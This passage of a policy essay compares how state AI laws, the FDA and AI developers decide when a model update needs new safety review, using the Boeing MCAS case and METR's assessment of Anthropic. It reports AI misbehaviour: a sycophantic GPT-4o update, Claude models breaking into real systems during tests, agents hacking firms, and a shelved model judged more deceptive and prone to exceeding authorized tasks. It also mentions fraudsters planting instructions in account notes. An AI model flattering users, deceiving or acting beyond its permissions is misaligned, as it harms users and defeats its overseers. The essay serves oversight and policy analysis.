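The three state laws use nearly the same words. Under California's SB 53, any developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The National Law Review lists this among the duties already in force.

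A transparency report is not a safety review, and no state official has to approve it. The most informative parts apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a text of the bill from before its final passage, such a developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. (A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.)

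These requirements apply only if the developer considers the model substantially modified. The Illinois bill does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to describe, in a published safety framework, how it determines when a model has changed enough to require a report. New York's law has the same requirement, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In California, the framework must cover the criteria that trigger updates and required disclosures, according to Wilson Sonsini.

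Each large developer therefore writes its own definition. Publishing the criteria is better than leaving the decision to unwritten judgment, because outsiders can compare a release with them. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, a developer must also write, implement, and comply with its framework. But a company could adopt criteria so narrow that few updates would meet them. It could also revise them, although the Illinois bill would require it to publish the revision and a justification within 30 days.

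The word "modified" is also a poor fit for new tools and permissions. The Illinois bill defines a frontier model by how its developer trained it, so giving the same trained model internet access does not obviously modify it. A developer could write its criteria to cover new tools, but the bill's wording does not clearly require this. The European code mentions tools explicitly.

California and New York have different ways of challenging the developer's decision. California relies on its attorney general, according to a separate California Legislature analysis. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can adopt regulations under the RAISE Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. That office could presumably define "substantially modified" itself, taking the most important choice away from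 developers. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The bill prohibited misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This defense would probably cover what a developer said about the risk of an update it honestly misjudged, but perhaps not a failure to publish a report.

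Illinois will also require an annual outside audit starting in 2028. Under the bill, the auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

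An auditor could discover that an update met the developer's own criteria for a report but never got one. This would be a valuable check, and the FAA had nothing quite like it for MCAS. But the auditor's task is to check compliance, and the bill does not expressly require the auditor to judge whether the criteria are sensible. An audit could also come many months after the update.

A developer does not need a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, however much the model changes, because the duty begins when the developer makes the model available to somebody else. The Illinois bill partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

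### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize some changes to medical devices that contain AI before the manufacturer makes them. Congress authorized these "predetermined change control plans" in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on their use for AI software in December 2024. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorizes both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

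Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumors in lung scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners, provided each new version finds at least as many tumors as the old one in a specified test. The plan would not cover a version that failed the test, and because it is limited to lung tumors, it would not cover one that also diagnosed heart disease.

The manufacturer still decides whether a change fits the plan, so the FDA does not examine every update. But the FDA agreed to the limits and tests before the company had a finished update it was eager to release.

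Without a plan, the FDA's ordinary rules apply, and they are more like the others. For most devices that need FDA clearance, the manufacturer must file again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer first decides whether a change meets that standard, but the FDA can later inspect the manufacturer's records and disagree.

| Regime | What triggers a new review or report | Who decides first | Who can challenge the decision |
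|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Something has "materially undermined" the case for accepting the risks | Provider | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | A "substantially modified" model | Developer | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | A "substantially modified" model | Developer | State authorities, including an office that can write rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | A "substantially modified" model | Developer | Attorney general, with annual outside audits from 2028 |
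| FDA change control plan | A change outside the authorized plan | Manufacturer, within limits the FDA has agreed | FDA |

This kind of plan is easiest to write for a device with one purpose and a clear measure of success. The European Model Report is similar in some ways, since it lists the developer's plans and the conditions that would invalidate its safety case. But the developer can proceed without the AI Office agreeing to either.

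### The developers' own policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before any of these laws required them. The companies revise these frameworks often, so the 2025 versions show their approach but may no longer be in force.

Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a comprehensive new assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of improvements had accumulated. The six-month rule was a sensible protection against gradual change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, and the company promised to publish summaries of its findings when it released a model.

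OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered new or updated releases that could plausibly reach a dangerous capability level that existing safeguards did not address. Examples included incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains and significant changes in how people could use a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the company's leadership decided, and a board committee oversaw the process. OpenAI promised to publish results for "major" deployments, which left the company to decide which deployments were major.

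Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework required a further risk assessment if a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Internal governance bodies made the decisions, and the company published information about its models in documents called model cards.

All three policies tied new reviews mainly to increases in capability. That focus is reasonable for the severe risks they were written to address, such as help with biological weapons, but it is less useful when an update makes a model behave worse without making it more capable.

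### When the classification mattered

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company had trained the new version to be more helpful, but it flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had felt the updated model's behavior was slightly off. But its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and the tests it used to approve releases did not include a specific one for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI decided to release the update and did not announce it beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle.

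OpenAI had reviewed the update, but it misjudged what kind of change it was making and relied on measurements that did not cover the problem. The testers who noticed something wrong could not block the release by themselves. OpenAI later said it would treat such behavior problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even if the measurements looked good.

The European code might not have caught the mistake. It can require a full reassessment before release when a provider deliberately changes a model's tendencies, but only if the provider recognizes the change as material. The reassessment would also have focused on large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and mass manipulation, and flattery might not have counted as one.

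Eleven days before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanied its major models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", so it would not get one. OpenAI published some safety results in May, when it added the model to ChatGPT.

OpenAI used its own definition of "frontier" to decide that GPT-4.1 did not need a public report, even though the model outperformed GPT-4o at programming. Nothing suggests that GPT-4.1 was dangerous. The state laws have since defined a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. A developer can no longer avoid a report just because it has a more capable model, but it still decides when a modification is substantial.

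A model can also gain an important new permission without anyone deciding to grant it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Rules for classifying changes can't help when nobody knows a change has happened, so developers also need to check which tools and connections a model actually has.

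By December 6, 2026, the European Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and three other firms. The Commission could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The AI Act could complicate this because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers are still using for research before release.

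OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, is the best evidence that a developer can rule against itself. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

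Giving up a planned release is expensive, and this time OpenAI acted on doubts about a model's behavior before the public had used it. The decision is weaker evidence of how the company treats an update it considers too small for the same tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and neither the EU code nor any of the three state laws required a regulator to approve it first.

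## Whether the comparison holds and who should classify changes to AI models

An AI developer deciding whether an update needs another safety review is in much the same position as Boeing in 2016. Its staff know more about the product than anyone outside the company. A "minor" label saves them work and lets the company release the update sooner. Anyone checking the label has to rely largely on documents and test results from the developer.

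People can misclassify a change without being dishonest. The engineers who called the June 2016 changes to MCAS minimal were probably sincere, and as far as anyone knows, so were the OpenAI staff who expected the April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle.

Writers on AI policy have mostly used the MAX as a warning about self-regulation. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), a proposal for governments to license private regulators that AI companies would have to hire, cites press reports that Boeing managers discouraged employees from reporting safety problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts more emphasis on delegation. It gives a figure of 96 percent for the share of the MAX's parts that Boeing certified itself, and concludes that AI auditors must be genuinely independent third parties. (The House committee's count was 87 percent of certification plans, four months before the FAA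 approved the aircraft.)

Independence is a sensible requirement, but the MAX record suggests that it is not enough. The FAA was independent of Boeing, yet its certification engineers did not learn what had changed even while the agency still had the power to approve the safety assessments. An independent auditor reading the same outdated plans would have been misled too. (This is an inference from the record, and neither work draws it.)

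In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, Hunt (2020) studied how the aviation industry was adopting AI. According to Gupta's *Research summary* (2020), Hunt used aviation as a case study in applying safety standards gradually, starting with less critical uses. He identified differences, including that developers change AI systems faster and that machine-learning models are more opaque than traditional software. His study came out a month before the House committee's final report, so he could not draw on most of the evidence about how Boeing and the FAA had handled MCAS.

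### Where aircraft and AI models differ

When a Boeing engineer called a failure "hazardous", the FAA knew what the word meant and how rare the failure had to be. AI has no such agreed scale, and neither the EU nor the United States issues anything like a type certificate for a model. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that her field has no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute.

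The lack of standards makes a developer's "minor" label harder to challenge, which is a reason not to trust developers with the decision. But it handicaps outside reviewers as well. (Agreed ratings are no guarantee either. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS on the standard scale and got it badly wrong, although investigators could at least trace the mistake to particular assumptions about pilots.)

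The pace of change is a better argument for letting the developer classify changes. The FAA took about five years to certify the MAX, whereas an AI developer may alter a model's training, instructions or tools many times a year and could not wait months for an outside review of each change. Someone has to sort the changes quickly, and the developer's staff are already there. But more decisions mean more mistakes. A developer that labels 400 changes minor in a year and is wrong about 1 percent of them will skip four necessary reviews.

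AI developers can test changes faster than aircraft makers can. Boeing needed a simulator session or a flight to find out how a change behaved, but an AI developer can run thousands of automated tests overnight. The developer can therefore run all of them on every update, without first deciding whether the update needs testing.

This works only for problems that the tests cover, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery when it approved the GPT-4o update. Good scores can also mislead because, as Cotra points out, it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught a model to do well on the companies' alignment benchmarks. The opacity that Hunt noted makes this worse, because a reviewer cannot calculate how a model will respond to an unfamiliar request. An engineer who knew how fast MCAS moved the stabilizer, by contrast, could calculate how far it would move in four seconds.

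An AI developer can also undo a change more easily than an aircraft manufacturer can. OpenAI began restoring the old GPT-4o three days after the update. The FAA grounded the MAX just as quickly after the second crash, but Boeing had no earlier version of MCAS to go back to, and the aircraft stayed grounded for 20 months. Lighter review therefore seems reasonable for changes whose harm would show up quickly and be easy to repair.

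Withdrawing an AI model does not undo many of the harms it can cause, such as a customer's loss of money to fraud or a leak of private records. A developer that has published a model's weights also cannot recall the copies. An update can reach millions of people on its first day, while only about 250 MAX aircraft were in service when the first one crashed.

The last difference is a strong reason not to rely on a review at release. Boeing's test crews flew the MAX before the FAA certified it, but airlines could not carry passengers on it until then. An AI company can let thousands of its employees use a new model before any outsider has examined it. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release does not adequately manage the risks, because models can be dangerous earlier. A model that helps write the code and design the experiments for its successor can have a large effect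 even if the company never sells it.

### When "the model has not changed" is true

Suppose a phone company uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about their bills. The developer reviewed the model before release and found it safe for that job. A new version of the product lets the assistant switch customers to another plan, update their contact details and move their phone numbers to new SIM cards. The model's weights haven't changed, so it would get the same scores on every test from the original review.

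The developer can truthfully write "the model has not changed" on the form used to decide whether the product needs another review. The model's permissions have changed, but the form has no question about them.

The new permissions affect much more than phone bills. Many banks send login codes by text message, so a thief who takes over a customer's number may also get into the customer's bank account. Suppose the original review found that the assistant made a serious mistake in one of every 10,000 conversations. At 50,000 conversations a day, that is five wrong answers a day, which is annoying but tolerable. With the new permissions, the same error rate could mean five wrong changes to people's accounts every day.

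The rate may not stay the same, either. Fraudsters had little reason to trick an assistant that could only explain bills, but now they have a good reason. The MAX's angle-of-attack vane, by contrast, was no more likely to fail after the redesign than before.

The assistant now depends on the phone company's identity check to be right about who is asking. Asking for a date of birth may be enough before reading out a bill, but it is a poor safeguard before handing over a phone number. The assistant also reads notes and messages stored in the account, and a fraudster may be able to plant instructions there. None of these systems has changed, so a review limited to the parts the update alters would miss them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review proposed looking at "areas affecting a change" to close the same gap.

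The original review also assumed that a person would read each answer before anything happened. The phone company could have an employee approve every action, but an employee who has approved 500 correct requests in a row may not read the next one carefully. The safety case would still depend on human behavior that nobody had measured, as Boeing's did.

Old assumptions can fail even when nobody has updated anything. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's disclosure of a gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that help prevent misuse. Anthropic had not noticed the gap for eleven months, and any review in that time that assumed the filter worked was too optimistic.

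Both the people who reviewed the model and the staff who run the identity check should hear about the change, because each group knows something the other needs. At the FAA, nobody combined what the test pilots and the safety engineers knew. The phone company might grant the permissions itself, using the developer's general-purpose tools, in which case the developer may not know about them.

A new review can reuse the developer's tests of whether the model would help someone make a weapon, because the phone company's permissions don't affect that. It needs new work on fraud, the identity check and the employees who approve requests. How the developer classifies the change matters mainly because nobody does this work if the change is labeled "minor".

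### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic recently gave outsiders an unusual amount of access to check a judgment of this kind. Its safety policy contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Deciding whether this has happened is a form of change classification, though it concerns the pace of a whole research program rather than an update to one model.

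In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less confident in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company gave a central estimate of just under two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

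METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR and Anthropic had also disagreed in May, when METR (2026) accepted the "very low" risk in Anthropic's February report but judged the company's evidence inadequate to establish it. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

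FAA engineers might have found problems like these in 2016 if they had seen Boeing's internal analyses. METR found them because it could compare the AI company's public statements with the material behind them.

The broader assessment took more than eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use, but did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use its models for free.

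METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. The estimate from Anthropic's main benchmark index was 1.9 times, and other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With a policy threshold of two, the choice of method could determine whether the threshold was crossed, so applying it would still require judgment.

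The week METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, concluded from METR's published report that Anthropic had already crossed it. That conclusion is open to disagreement because METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, while the threshold covers overall progress.

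Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that the company's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

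Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk METR was assessing. The redactions also serve the company's commercial interests. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, whereas FAA engineers in 2016 had no list of what they were missing.

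The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX, but its safety engineers did not know how MCAS had changed. METR, by contrast, learned a great deal about Anthropic's work but had no power to stop any of it. Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and partway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

Two months earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do the job because it had too few staff, Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had, and its social ties to AI companies would disqualify a financial auditor. METR had disclosed such ties and said that it worked in a building that also hosted AI company staff. During the assessment, one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked the person's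 work.

METR's findings partly answer Gyges, because a captured reviewer would be unlikely to announce that the company might already be past its own threshold. His point about authority still holds. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, yet METR cannot do this work without access that the company chooses to give. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

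Other developers can also choose how much access to offer outside assessors. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them on November 16, 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. An earlier post, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), backed a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and see the full evidence; in Boeing's case, Congress did not get the company's records until after the crashes.

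### Who should make the decision

Leaving classification to the developer has practical advantages. Only its staff see every change, and they can often decide in an afternoon. They may also notice problems that no rule covers, as a Boeing representative did in December 2015 when asking about a single sensor. A developer can also commit in advance to the scope of an assessment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic argued that its assessment of two Claude models also applied to future models within a stated scope. An outsider could later check whether a new model fell within that scope.

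But the Boeing representative's colleagues reassured him, and the question went no further. A developer that classifies its own changes would need someone who can require a review without first persuading the people who want to release the product.

A law with fixed triggers would end many arguments about what counts as minor. For example, it could require a new review whenever a model gains the ability to change people's accounts, which would cover the phone company's assistant no matter how safe its developer thought it was. In 2016, a rule requiring a new assessment for any large increase in an automatic system's authority would have covered MCAS's change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

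That rule is easy to write in hindsight. Legislators tend to base triggers on past accidents, and the next dangerous change may not resemble the last one. Fixed triggers also require reviews of harmless changes, and companies can sometimes get around them. If the law exempted actions that a person approves, a company could avoid a review by adding an "approve" button that employees press without reading what they are approving.

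An outside body gains nothing from an early release, and if it worked with several developers, it could compare how they treated similar changes. *Certified Safe* (2024) outlines a strict version in which a frontier AI developer would need one approval to train a model and another to deploy it, both with safety and security conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* favors private auditors under public oversight.

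Outside bodies can become too close to the companies they oversee. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* cites a 2012 investigation in which the inspector general substantiated complaints that FAA managers had overridden their own staff's efforts to hold Boeing accountable. It also uses the example of credit rating agencies to argue that a threat to withdraw a private reviewer's approval may not be believable. Classifying hundreds of updates a year at several companies would also take far more people than METR's small team, which spent eleven weeks largely on one question at one company.

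The four explanations of the MAX case are a useful test of these positions. The matches below between explanations and positions are inferences from the record and do not come from any of the works above.

| What went wrong in the MAX case | If the developer classifies | If the law fixes triggers | If an outside body classifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company concealed the change | Would not help, because the same company controls the label | Makes the duty to disclose clearer, but somebody still has to discover a breach | Helps if the body can inspect systems and records itself |
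| The rules did not require a review | Helps only if the developer's own criteria are broader than the law | Helps if the triggers cover new permissions and whatever the change relies on | Helps if the body can order a review on its own judgment |
| Delegation left the regulator out of the decision | Repeats the arrangement | Removes some of the company's discretion, but it still reports the facts | Helps if information reaches the body directly |
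| A review would have accepted the design | Would not help if the developer's tests share its assumptions | Would not help, because a trigger only starts a review | Helps only if the reviewers question the assumptions |

The positions have different weaknesses, so a mixture looks better than any one of them. The law could name a few changes that always need a review, the developer could classify the rest, and an outside body could check those labels. In the earlier example, if the outside body examined 20 of the 400 changes at random, it would have only about a 19 percent chance of including any of the four wrongly labeled minor. If it examined 100, the chance would be just under 70 percent. It would do better to start with changes that give a model new permissions or remove a human check.

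Reviewing exactly the right changes would still not solve the problem of shared assumptions. For the phone company's assistant, reviewers could test such assumptions by giving ordinary support staff a long run of requests, including a few fraudulent ones, and counting how many of the fraudulent ones they approve. Boeing never ran the equivalent test with ordinary airline crews.
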